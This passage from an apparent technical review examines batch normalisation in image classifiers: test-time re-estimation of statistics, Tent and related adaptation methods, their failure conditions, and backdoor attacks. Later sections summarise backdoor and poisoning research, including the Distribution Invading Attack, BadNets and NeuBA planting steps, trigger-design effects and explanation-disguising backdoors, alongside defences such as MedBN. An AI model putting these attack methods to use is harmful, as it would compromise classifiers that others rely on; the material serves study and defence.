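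Training a small ResNet-20 directly on images with each corruption showed how much more accuracy was possible. At medium severity, the ordinary network classified 33.4% of images with Gaussian noise correctly. Re-estimating the statistics raised that to 62.3%, while training on the noise itself gave 87.6%. Even on this corruption, where re-estimation helped most, it fell about 25 percentage points short of what the same network could learn.

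### Looking up stored statistics

Both methods assume that several images with the same corruption arrive together. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh (2023), in *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness*, designed a method to work on one image at a time. They prepared a table of BN statistics in advance, with one entry for each of the 15 standard corruptions and one for clean images. A small second network predicts which corruption an image has, and the main network loads the matching statistics before classifying it.

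The second network looks at the image's Fourier spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of brightness to fine detail. Blur weakens the fine waves and noise strengthens them, so corruptions are easier to tell apart in the spectrum than in the pixels. The raw numbers vary by several orders of magnitude, which makes training unstable. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh therefore rescale the strength |F| of each wave using its average strength A in clean images:

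rescaled strength = log( |F| / A + 1 )

The detector was trained on 100 images for each corruption and severity. It chose the correct answer from 16 options 65.9% of the time on ImageNet-C and 49.2% on CIFAR-10-C. The same kind of network, given pixels instead, was right 6.3% and 7.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Many of the detector's mistakes do little harm, because it mostly confuses similar corruptions, such as two kinds of noise, whose statistics are nearly interchangeable.

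For the table entries, they averaged the clean and corrupted statistics with equal weight. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.1% to 42.4%, and a ResNet-20's on CIFAR-10-C from 68.0% to 75.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point or less on both datasets, because the detector sometimes misclassifies clean images as corrupted. The ImageNet-C gain is less than half of what Benz and colleagues got by computing statistics on 32 images whose shared corruption was known.

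The table is more useful when the corruption keeps changing. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh fed networks batches of 16 images and switched to another corruption after a set number of batches. They compared their method with ordinary re-estimation based on the last ten batches. Ordinary re-estimation did better only for some of the networks, and only when each corruption lasted for 32 batches, or 512 images. The ten-batch window probably put it at a disadvantage, though, since a shorter window would have dropped images with the previous corruption sooner.

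A more serious weakness is that the detector has to be trained on every corruption in advance. ImageNet-C's rules exclude such training, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of methods that did without it. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh acknowledge that their system can't yet handle an unfamiliar corruption and suggest adding table entries as new kinds appear.

### Tuning the scale and shift as well

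Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, kept re-estimation as a first step and added a second, in which the network also adjusts each BN layer's scale γ and shift β. Labels would normally guide such an adjustment. Tent uses the network's own uncertainty instead, measured by the entropy of its predictions. If the network gives the classes probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

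With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, and three equal probabilities give 1.10. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often correct and entropy rises as corruption gets worse.

For each batch, Tent normalises the inputs to every BN layer with the batch statistics and makes its predictions. It then adjusts each layer's scale γ and shift β with a small gradient step that lowers the average entropy of those predictions. The new values take effect from the next batch. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, which limits how far the network can drift from what it learned in training. With a single image, the network could lower the entropy by assigning more probability to its initial prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. Tent makes this harder by using the same γ and β for the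 whole batch.

On ImageNet-C, re-estimation alone gave an error rate of 49.9%, and Tent lowered it to 44.0%. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the error fell from 40.8% without adaptation to 17.3% with re-estimation and 14.3% with Tent, so re-estimation accounts for nearly nine tenths of the improvement there. When Wang and colleagues updated all of the network's weights in the same way, the network never did better than it had without adaptation.

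Wang and colleagues compared the signals inside an adapted network with those that clean images produce. Re-estimation moved the signals for noisy images closer to the clean ones. Tent, which also adjusts γ and β, moved them further from the clean ones but closer to those of a network tuned with the correct labels. So re-estimation seems to partly undo the corruption's effect, while adjusting γ and β seems to adapt the network to classify images that are still corrupted.

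Many later methods try to make Tent's updates more reliable. EATA updates only on images whose entropy is below a set threshold, and SAR looks for parameter values around which the entropy changes little, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes. Others try to improve the statistics, such as RoTTA, which keeps a pool of earlier images so that its statistics come from a more balanced sample, according to *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025).

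### Where plain re-estimation stands in 2026

Newer methods are clearly more accurate when they have enough time. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested nine methods on a ResNet-50, using ImageNet-C images at the highest severity in batches of 64. They first let each method take as long as it needed. Then they sent a new batch every 39.9 milliseconds, about as long as the unadapted network takes to process one, and counted any batch a method missed as wrong. The table includes two methods from 2024, DeYO and CMF, and ETA, a simplified version of EATA.

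| Method | Accuracy, no time limit | Time per batch, relative to the 39.9 ms allowance | Accuracy, tight deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 0.97 | 18.2% |
| Re-estimation only (AdaBN) | 31.7% | 1.03 | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 2.43 | 16.6% |
| SAR | 44.1% | 4.89 | 7.8% |
| ETA | 48.4% | 2.45 | 18.7% |
| DeYO | 48.8% | 3.25 | 14.3% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 4.01 | 11.5% |

Without a time limit, re-estimation provides 13.5 of the 30.9 percentage points that CMF gains. That share varies a lot by corruption. For brightness, re-estimation reaches 65.3% accuracy and the best method reaches 68.0%, but for contrast they reach 16.9% and 47.2%. On defocus blur, re-estimation slightly lowers accuracy.

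Under the tightest deadline that Sreeram and colleagues tried, re-estimation did best of all nine methods. The methods that compute gradients spend most of their time on that calculation and miss more than half of the batches. When the time between batches was four times as long, the ranking was almost the same as without a limit. Re-estimation is therefore the better choice for a system with almost no time to spare, such as one already handling as many camera feeds as it can.

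Adapting the BN layers is also hard to replace. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tested adapting an extra trainable layer instead. On ImageNet-C, with batches of 16, an unadapted ResNet-50 had an error rate of 82.0%. Tent lowered it to 63.6% when it adapted the BN layers and to 71.0% when it adapted the extra layer. Adapting both gave 63.5%.

More elaborate systems also include re-estimation as one component. Some use two copies of a network, with a "teacher" supplying provisional labels for a "student". *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that one such method, CoTTA, uses batch statistics, while RoTTA and AdaContrast use moving averages. The paper also tests a teacher with fixed statistics from training, and concludes that adapting the statistics can substantially reduce the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Continual Test-Time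 Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for conditions that keep changing, lists adapting normalisation layers as one approach among many, alongside teacher-student systems and small added modules.

Recent work also increasingly uses networks without BN layers. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) tests Tent, SAR and DeYO on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier that uses layer normalisation. Unlike plain re-estimation, Tent and its successors work without BN, because they can adjust the scale and shift in these other normalisation layers.

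## When does re-estimating the statistics at test time fail?

Re-estimation works best when each batch contains many images from a mixture of classes, all with the same corruption. Most benchmarks meet these conditions. Sreeram and colleagues, for instance, shuffled the images, tested one corruption at a time and reset every method before the next corruption. When a batch is small, lacks a mixture of classes or contains several corruptions, the new statistics can fit the images worse than the recorded ones, and accuracy can fall below that of the unadapted network. The same can happen when the new images differ from the training set in content rather than style. Re-estimation also creates a security problem, because one user's images can change the result for another's.

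### Too few images

Schneider and colleagues showed that adapting to a single image can be worse than not adapting at all, unless the statistics recorded during training keep enough weight. This is because statistics estimated from one image are very unreliable.

Estimating the statistics from a single image causes a further problem. The layer subtracts each channel's mean over that image, so the channel's average output is always β, whatever the image shows. If a channel responds to fur, for example, its average would normally be high in a close-up of a cat, which is useful evidence. Normalising the image on its own removes that evidence, and a network trained with BN, unlike one trained with instance normalisation, has not learned to do without it.

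Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, tested how many images a test batch needs when the statistics are computed from that batch alone. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, 100 images per batch gave good results and larger batches added little. On ImageNet-C, the improvement levelled off between 100 and 250 images.

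They also computed the statistics on only the first batch for each corruption and severity, then reused them for all later batches. This worked almost as well, so a system doesn't need a large batch for every prediction as long as the corruption stays the same.

### Batches dominated by one class

Suppose a channel has a value of about 10 for cars and about 2 for pedestrians. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, so cars are normalised to 1 and pedestrians to −1. If the batch instead contains only cars, with values of 9, 10, 10 and 11, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the cars are normalised to −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The car with a value of 9 now has a lower normalised value than the pedestrians had in the mixed batch. The layer has removed what the cars have in common and magnified the small differences between them.

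Real images often arrive in this way. A camera on a motorway sees mostly cars, for example. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, tested re-estimation on streams in which images of the same class tended to arrive together. They used a ResNet-18, batches of 64 and the highest severity. The figures are error rates:

| Benchmark | No adaptation | Re-estimation, shuffled images | Re-estimation, classes grouped together |
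|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 42.3% | 21.6% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 66.6% | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 86.1% | 76.0% | 96.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the order of the images turned a 21-point improvement into a 31-point loss. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100-C, perhaps because its 100 classes left more variety in each batch. Gong and colleagues sorted the ImageNet-C images by class, which is harsher than most real streams. But they found the same problem on consecutive frames from driving videos with simulated rain, where re-estimation raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%.

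Larger batches help because they're more likely to include several classes, but they also delay predictions. Gong and colleagues' method, NOTE, instead changes the normalisation layer and chooses which images to learn from.

The new layer uses the recorded mean unless an image's own mean differs from it by more than chance would explain. The threshold is 4σ/√L, where σ is the recorded standard deviation and L is the number of positions in the grid. If the difference is larger, the layer shifts the mean by only the excess. For example, if the recorded mean is 10, σ is 5 and the grid has 100 positions, the threshold is 2. The layer then subtracts 10 for an image with a mean of 11.5 and 13 for one with a mean of 15. It adjusts the variance similarly.

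NOTE also stores 64 recent images, balanced across the classes that the network has predicted, and uses them to update the statistics, the scale and the shift. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 21.1% with the classes grouped together and 20.1% with the images shuffled. The new layer alone had an error of 24.6% in either order. The main drawback is that Gong and colleagues trained their networks with the new layer from the start, so NOTE isn't a simple fix for a network already trained with ordinary BN.

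### Several corruptions in one batch

If a batch contains images with different corruptions, the layer computes one mean and variance for all of them, which may fit none of them well. In the earlier fog example, the clean values had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the foggy ones had 15 and 2.5. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.7. With the recorded statistics, the layer's average output is 1 on clean images and 3 on foggy ones. With the mixed batch's statistics, the foggy average improves to about 2.1, which is closer to 1, but the clean average moves away from 1 to about −0.1.

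Nado and colleagues mixed 5 and then 19 kinds of corruption in batches of 500. Re-estimation helped less as they added more kinds, but even with 19 it worked better than using the recorded statistics. One likely reason is that many corruptions affect a channel in similar ways, so statistics averaged over them are still closer to those of each corruption than the clean statistics are.

Larger batches make the average more accurate, but one average still can't fit every corruption. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tested this with Tent, which also adjusts the scale and shift. When 15 corruptions were mixed together, accuracy generally rose with batch size, up to 1,024 images, but stayed below the average accuracy from adapting to each corruption separately.

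### Failures caused by Tent's updates

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, tested Tent under all three of these conditions and identified BN as a major cause of its failures. They compared a ResNet-50 with BN, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer with layer normalisation. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, before and after adaptation with Tent:

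| Condition | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 18.0% → 0.1% | 30.6% → 21.5% | 29.9% → 47.7% |
| Images sorted by class | 18.0% → 2.1% | 30.6% → 22.0% | 29.9% → 47.3% |
| 15 corruptions mixed | 18.0% → 2.3% | 30.6% → 13.4% | 29.9% → 16.5% |

When images arrived one at a time, the network with BN did no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. But Tent also harmed the network with group normalisation in every condition, so BN's statistics can't be the only cause. Tent trains a network to make confident predictions, which the network can do by giving every image the same label. Niu and colleagues saw this collapse in the network with group normalisation, where a few images with very large gradients seemed to trigger it.

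The causes probably differ between conditions. Gong and colleagues showed that when images arrive sorted by class, re-estimation fails even without Tent's updates. With mixed corruptions, the updates seem to do more harm than re-estimation. A related method, EATA, also normalises with batch statistics, yet it raised the same BN network's accuracy on the mixture from 18.0% to 26.8%. EATA ignores uncertain predictions and uses 2,000 clean images to keep the network from drifting too far. At medium severity, Tent also raised the BN network's accuracy on the mixture, from 39.7% to 41.1%.

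Niu and colleagues' solution, SAR, also ignores uncertain predictions. It restores the original scales and shifts if the network's average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse. They used it with group and layer normalisation, and it improved average accuracy in all six cases. On the mixture, it reached 38.3% with group normalisation and 57.1% with layer normalisation.

Recent work still uses these conditions as standard hard cases. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* tests all three on ImageNet-C, but only on networks without BN. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* tests a ResNet-50 on batches that mix several corruptions and reports about a 5% improvement over DeYO, the strongest earlier method. *MixTTA* (2026) found that a competing method, LinearTCA+, gained very little on mixed batches. MixTTA did better, probably because it corrects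 the signals using the current images rather than a fixed target.

### Changes in content

Re-estimation helps when a change in the inputs resembles a new style. If the style hasn't changed, there is nothing to correct, and the layer replaces statistics from the whole training set with noisier estimates from a small batch.

Nado and colleagues found that re-estimation lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs chosen to match the original ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, it only raised another network's accuracy from 1.8% to 1.9%. It did make both networks less overconfident, so it may still be useful where the probabilities matter as well as the labels.

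The benefit also shrinks as corruption becomes milder. On CIFAR-10-C, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found that Tent added 24.9 percentage points of accuracy at the highest severity but only 4.0 at the lowest. A system that mostly receives ordinary photographs could therefore lose more accuracy on them than it gains on the occasional corrupted ones.

Some networks may not need new statistics even for corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, re-estimation reduced the accuracy of Noisy Student, a network trained with the help of 300 million extra images. Nado and colleagues suspect that many of those images already looked like the corrupted ones, so the recorded statistics suited both clean and corrupted images. They did not test this explanation. Training on varied images doesn't always remove the benefit of re-estimation, which still improved the networks that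 Schneider and colleagues took from DeepAugment and AugMix.

### One user's images can affect another's result

Re-estimating the statistics on each batch makes every prediction depend on the other images in the batch, as in training. An attacker who can submit images to a shared system could therefore change the prediction for someone else's image without modifying it.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, demonstrated this with what they call the Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker adds a few specially designed images to a batch, and these distort the statistics at one BN layer after another. In the targeted version, the aim is to make the network give one particular innocent image a label of the attacker's choice. The table shows how often this succeeded against plain re-estimation, with 200 images per batch:

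| Hostile images in the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | – | – | 80.8% |
| 10 (5%) | 25.9% | 46.8% | 99.5% |
| 20 (10%) | 55.5% | 93.7% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 92.8% | 100% | – |

Tent was nearly as vulnerable on ImageNet-C, where attacks using 10 hostile images succeeded 98.7% of the time. A second version of the attack, designed to cause as many errors as possible, used 20 hostile images per batch and raised the error rate on the other ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%.

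Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more BN layers are easier to attack. On CIFAR-10-C, attacks using 40 malicious images succeeded 92.8% of the time against a ResNet with 28 BN layers and 79.1% against a VGG with 16. These networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Wu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's weights and can see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. They acknowledge that this would often be difficult in practice. Their results are best read as a worst case, and don't show how often an ordinary user could do the same.

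As a defence, they blended the recorded statistics with the re-estimated ones, giving the recorded statistics 60% of the weight because hostile test images can't change them. They also used only recorded statistics in the last few BN layers, where the attack had the most effect. This should reduce accuracy only slightly, since Benz and colleagues found that correcting the statistics in the last third of a network's layers hardly helped. Together, these changes lowered the attack's success rate by about 50% for an ordinary network on ImageNet-C, with a negligible loss of accuracy. However, an attacker could still defeat them by adding more hostile images.

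Reusing statistics from an earlier batch, as Nado and colleagues did, would also stop hostile images from affecting the other images in their batch, but it would be safe only if the earlier batch contained no hostile images.

### Replacing the mean with the median

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler defence, subtracting each channel's median instead of its mean. The median is the middle value when the values are in order.

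The numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean and median of 10. If an attacker changes the 8 to 1,000, the mean jumps to 208.4, but the median only moves to 11. If the attacker also changes the 9 to 1,000, the median moves to 12, which is still one of the unaltered values. The attacker has to change a third number, and so control the majority, to push the median up to 1,000. Park and colleagues prove more generally that an attacker who controls a single value can move the mean by any amount, but one who controls only a minority of the values can't push the median outside the range of the unaltered ones.

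MedBN still uses a mean to measure spread. For values z₁ to zₘ with median η, it computes

ρ² = ((z₁ − η)² + … + (zₘ − η)²) / m

and divides by ρ where BN would divide by the standard deviation. One extreme value can still make ρ very large, so the proof covers only part of the layer. Park and colleagues tried using a median for the spread as well. It gave strong protection but lowered accuracy substantially, so they kept the mean there.

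They tested plain re-estimation with 200 images per batch, of which 40 were hostile on the two CIFAR benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C. In each cell, the first figure is for the mean and the second for the median:

| Benchmark | Success of targeted attack | Error on other images, second version of attack | Error with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9% → 19.2% | 31.0% → 22.3% | 14.9% → 15.2% |
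| CIFAR-100-C | 91.8% → 2.8% | 59.8% → 48.6% | 40.1% → 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 97.8% → 0.4% | 81.5% → 69.7% | 66.6% → 69.6% |

When no attacker is present, using the median raises error by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C. The increase on ImageNet-C is large enough to matter for a system that attackers are unlikely to reach. With the median, though, the attack added only about 0.2 points of error on ImageNet-C.

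The protection is weaker on CIFAR-10-C. When the attacker controlled 80 of the 200 images in the batch, the targeted attack still succeeded 38.3% of the time. The median stays within the range of values from the unaltered images, but a shift within that range can still change a prediction.

A moving average also gives good protection. Park and colleagues tested one that starts from the recorded statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 20%. On its own, it cut the targeted attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C to 18.2%, slightly better than MedBN alone. MedBN was clearly better on ImageNet-C, where the attack's success rate was 0.4%, compared with 11.0% for the moving average. Using both cut the CIFAR-10-C rate to 8.7%.

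Discarding uncertain predictions, as EATA and SAR do, gives much less protection. Park and colleagues found that the network's predictions on hostile images tend to be confident, so many of these images pass the filter. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, hostile images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards.

### Test-time adaptation on a backdoored network

In all these attacks, the network has no backdoor and the attacker interferes only while it is in use. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that is a little more like a backdoor, because it uses a trigger to make an adapting network misclassify only the intended images. But the attack exploits the adaptation rather than anything planted during training.

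No published study appears to have adapted a backdoored network to corrupted images and measured whether the trigger still worked. The nearest work seems to be *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023), which is about defending against backdoors at test time rather than adapting to corruption.

The result might depend on how many images in the batch carry the trigger. Suppose a backdoor neuron has unusually high values when the trigger is present. If every image carries the trigger, the batch mean rises and re-estimation would cancel much of the signal, just as it cancelled what the four cars had in common. If only one image in 100 carries it, the mean hardly changes and the signal would remain. An attacker's images would normally be a small part of the batch, so there is little reason to expect ordinary test-time adaptation to disable a backdoor by accident.

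## Does batch normalisation make a backdoor easier to plant?

BN may make an ordinary backdoor somewhat easier to plant, but the evidence is thin. No published study appears to have compared the same network with and without BN at low poisoning rates, where a difference would be easiest to see. The closest comparison found that BN helped one kind of attack and hindered another.

### What a fair test would need

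A fair test would train the same architecture with and without BN, using the same dataset, trigger and poisoning rate. Both versions would need well-chosen learning rates, because the effect of a different learning rate can easily be mistaken for an effect of BN, as may have happened in some of Galloway and colleagues' corruption tests. Repeated runs would show how much ASR varies by chance. A third version with group normalisation would help show whether any effect came from BN's use of batch statistics or from normalisation in general.

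Comparing how readily two networks learn a trigger requires a low poisoning rate, because strong attacks soon reach the maximum success rate as more images are poisoned. *BAN* (2024), a paper on a backdoor defence, reports that the simple patch attack from *BadNets* reached an attack success rate of 98.69% on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the training images carried the trigger, and 100% when 10% did. At the higher poisoning rate, the attack could reach 100% on both networks even if one learned the trigger much more readily.

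There is also a theoretical reason to look at low rates. In Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' linear model, the cost of relying on a normalised feature is proportional to its variance, s². Suppose one feature is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and a share p of the training images carry the trigger. Then

s² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.09 at a poisoning rate of 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. The rarer the trigger, the more easily a normalised model can rely on it. If deep networks behave the same way, which nobody has shown, BN would help the attacker most at low poisoning rates.

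### Backdoors in networks without BN

Gu and colleagues' digit network had no BN layers. In *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger network, a VGG16 also without BN layers, to recognise the faces of 526 people. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 95.52%.

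Zhou and colleagues also argue in the same paper that backdoors are hidden in BN layers. That may be true of some networks with BN layers, but the VGG16's backdoor must have been somewhere else.

Their other two networks, a ResNet20 and a MobileNet, had ASRs of 99.18% and 99.39%. We can't infer anything about BN from the small differences, because all three scores are close to the maximum and the VGG16 faced a different attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to produce very high values in chosen neurons.

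### The closest comparison

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, came closest to the fair test. They compared a 16-layer VGG with and without BN. They trained each version to classify small ImageNet pictures, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on a new task. The three tasks each had two classes: recyclable or organic waste, cats or dogs, and two kinds of traffic sign.

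For the *BadNets* attack, they poisoned the fine-tuning images with a small chessboard patch. Each cell gives the figure without BN, followed by the figure with BN:

| Attacker's target class | ASR | Clean accuracy of the backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Recyclable waste | 89.9% → 98.0% | 90.9% → 91.6% |
| Organic waste | 88.8% → 98.2% | 90.9% → 91.6% |
| Cat | 91.9% → 98.8% | 93.8% → 95.3% |
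| Dog | 89.2% → 99.1% | 93.8% → 95.3% |
| "Give way" sign | 91.2% → 96.0% | 98.5% → 98.8% |
| "Keep right" sign | 81.3% → 89.6% | 98.5% → 98.8% |

BN raised the ASR in all six cases, by 4.8 to 9.9 percentage points. Most of these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs without BN was 1 point or less in five of the six cases. Before any poisoning, the networks with and without BN classified clean data about equally well, with accuracies within 0.2 points of each other on every task.

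The result may still reflect how fast the networks learned. Zhang and colleagues list one set of fine-tuning settings for VGG, with 20 passes through the data, and BN usually speeds up training. Poisoning also lowered clean accuracy more in the network without BN, by between 1.4 and 2.3 points compared with 0.8 or 0.9 with BN, as one would expect if that network had not finished fitting the mixture of clean and poisoned images. With longer training, it might have caught up. If so, BN would still help an attacker when the victim stopped training early, but it would do so by helping the network learn everything faster, including the trigger.

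Zhang and colleagues don't state the poisoning rate and didn't vary it. Their comparison also covers only two classes and one architecture. It is the best direct evidence that BN helps an attacker, but it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The same paper has evidence in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack called NeuBA for attackers who publish a pre-trained network without knowing what others will use it for. It works as follows:

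1. During pre-training, the attacker adds a trigger to some images and trains the network to produce a fixed list of numbers for them, whatever the picture shows. The network learns its normal task at the same time.
2. A user downloads the network, adds a new final layer and fine-tunes everything on clean images of their own.
3. The new final layer assigns some class to the fixed list of numbers, so every image with that trigger gets the same class.

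The attacker can't know in advance which class that will be, so Zhang and colleagues planted six triggers with very different lists of numbers. This made it likely that, for each class, at least one trigger would lead to it.

Without batch normalisation (BN), the attacker could make the network predict either class in every task, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. With BN, all six triggers led to the same class in each of the waste and traffic-sign tasks, so the attacker could not produce the other class. In the cats-and-dogs task, the ASR with BN was 53.7% for cats and 80.0% for dogs. The same problem occurred in other networks with BN, such as ResNet.

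Zhang and colleagues noticed that the BN parameters of the backdoored network were much larger than those of a clean one. They guess that the backdoor was stored in those parameters and became distorted because the user's images differed from the pre-training images. They didn't test this, but it could explain why the two results differ. In the *BadNets* attack, the BN layers adjust to data that contains the trigger, while in NeuBA they adjust to clean data after the attacker has finished. BN might therefore help an attacker who poisons the final training data but hinder one who has to plant the backdoor earlier.

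### Why AlexNet is harder to backdoor

In *SoK*, a much larger study, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored networks and found that AlexNet was generally the hardest to backdoor. AlexNet was also the only one of their four architectures without BN; the others were ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and a 19-layer VGG with BN. This seems at first to show that BN makes networks vulnerable.

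The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, low enough for differences to show. Most runs used a square patch as the trigger, in three sizes, five positions and up to three colours.

However, the comparison treated AlexNet differently. Abad and colleagues took four pretrained networks and retrained only some layers of each. In ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, they retrained the last layer and every BN layer. AlexNet has no BN layers, so at first they retrained only its last layer, and the ASR was close to 0%.

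They then unfroze AlexNet's layers one after another. The backdoor began to work once all three fully connected layers at the end of the network were unfrozen, and they used this setup for most of the comparison. The backdoor was often still weak. On MNIST, the ASR stayed around 10% when the patch was 4% or 6% of the image's width, though an 8% patch could raise it to 80%. Their ASR includes images of the target class, so 10% means the backdoor did not work at all.

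Abad and colleagues suggest that larger networks are easier to backdoor because they have more room to learn unusual patterns. VGG was the largest of the four networks and usually the most vulnerable. But GoogLeNet has far fewer weights than AlexNet and was still easier to backdoor, so size alone can't explain the ranking. Abad and colleagues also point out that unfreezing more of AlexNet strengthened the backdoor without changing the network's size.

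Their other suggestion is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen signals during training. AlexNet applies it before the fully connected layers, and VGG applies it after them. The earlier placement might stop AlexNet from depending on the few signals that the patch produces. Abad and colleagues say they are unsure, and they did not test this by training AlexNet without dropout.

The retrained BN layers are at least as plausible an explanation. They occur throughout the other three networks, so training could strengthen a channel's response to the patch early on and carry it through to later layers. AlexNet's early layers were mostly fixed, so its final layers could use only whatever trace of the patch reached them. If this explanation is right, BN helped the attacker only because it provided adjustable parameters in networks that otherwise had almost none. That advantage may disappear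 when someone trains the whole network, because every layer can then adjust to the trigger.

Retraining a VGG without BN in the same way as AlexNet would help to separate these explanations, as would freezing the BN layers in the three networks that have them. The TinyImageNet results can't replace either experiment. Abad and colleagues unfroze some of AlexNet's early layers on that dataset, but its clean accuracy fell from about 46% to 22%, so it was no longer a competent classifier.

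The design of the trigger also had a very large effect on ASR. At a poisoning rate of 1%, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised ResNet's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. On CIFAR-10, a small white patch gave GoogLeNet an ASR of almost 90% at the lowest poisoning rate, compared with about 10% for a small black one. Comparisons of networks attacked with different triggers are therefore poor evidence about the effect of BN.

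Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, also found that attack success varied widely with the architecture and the trigger. In their experiments, regularisation usually lowered the ASR, although some forms had no effect or raised it slightly. BN can act as a regulariser, and this effect might make a backdoor harder to learn even if other effects of BN might make it easier.

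### Backdoors that manipulate explanations

BN also appears in research on a more specialised attack, which targets a network's explanations. These are heat maps that show which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction. They can expose an ordinary backdoor, because the trigger lights up on the map. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, studied three versions of an attack that manipulates them:

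- **Simple Fooling** changes the heat map but leaves the prediction alone.
- **Red Herring** changes both, so that the map draws attention to the wrong place.
- **Full Disguise** changes the prediction but keeps the map that the clean image would have produced.

The attacker fine-tunes a finished network on triggered images to reduce

λ × (explanation error) + (1 − λ) × (classification error)

where λ sets the balance between the two. Each error measures how far the network's output is from what the attacker wants.

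Kadir and colleagues ran these attacks on small ResNets with ordinary BN, with BN layers whose scale and shift could not be trained, and with no BN. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, with the range across three ways of producing the heat map. Simple Fooling has no ASR because it doesn't aim to change the prediction.

| Network | Red Herring | Full Disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BN | 100% | 100% |
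| BN without trainable scale and shift | 86–100% | 92–98% |
| No BN | 100% | 100% |

Removing BN did not protect the network. As in other studies, the scores are too close to the maximum to show whether BN made the attack easier. Kadir and colleagues also give no clean accuracy for the attacked networks without BN, so we cannot rule out that those attacks were easier to notice.

BN did affect where the changes occurred. Kadir and colleagues compared each layer's weights before and after the attack. The weights changed only slightly with ordinary BN, more when the scale and shift could not be trained, and most when there were no BN layers. So BN might make a backdoor harder to spot for a defender who compares a network's main weights with a trusted copy, but that would not mean the backdoor was easier to plant.

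In another test, the attacker altered all the weights except those in the BN layers. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 11.5%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, so any victim would notice. Kadir and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to alter the BN layers too. A simpler explanation is that the old BN values no longer suited the signals from the altered weights, a mismatch they also describe. The test doesn't show that the BN layers contained the backdoor, and none of the tests altered those layers alone.

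Their defence replaces every BN layer with channel-wise feature normalisation when the network is in use. The new layer re-estimates the normalisation statistics on the current batch and leaves out the scale and shift, which the attacker may have changed.

On CIFAR-10, the replacement layer lowered the ASR from 100% to 10% or less for both attacks. In 11 of the 12 cases, accuracy on triggered images recovered to between 66% and 89%. On a set of German traffic signs, the ASR fell to 0% in five of six cases but was still 57% in the other. The layer needs more than five images per batch to work well, although the ASR was very low even with one.

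These results may be too favourable, because Kadir and colleagues report results for triggered and clean images separately. Batch statistics should cancel far more of a trigger's signal when every image in the batch carries it, including when the batch is a single image, than when most of the batch is clean. Leaving out the scale and shift might still weaken the backdoor in a mostly clean batch, but measuring by how much would require a test on mixed batches.

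### Federated learning

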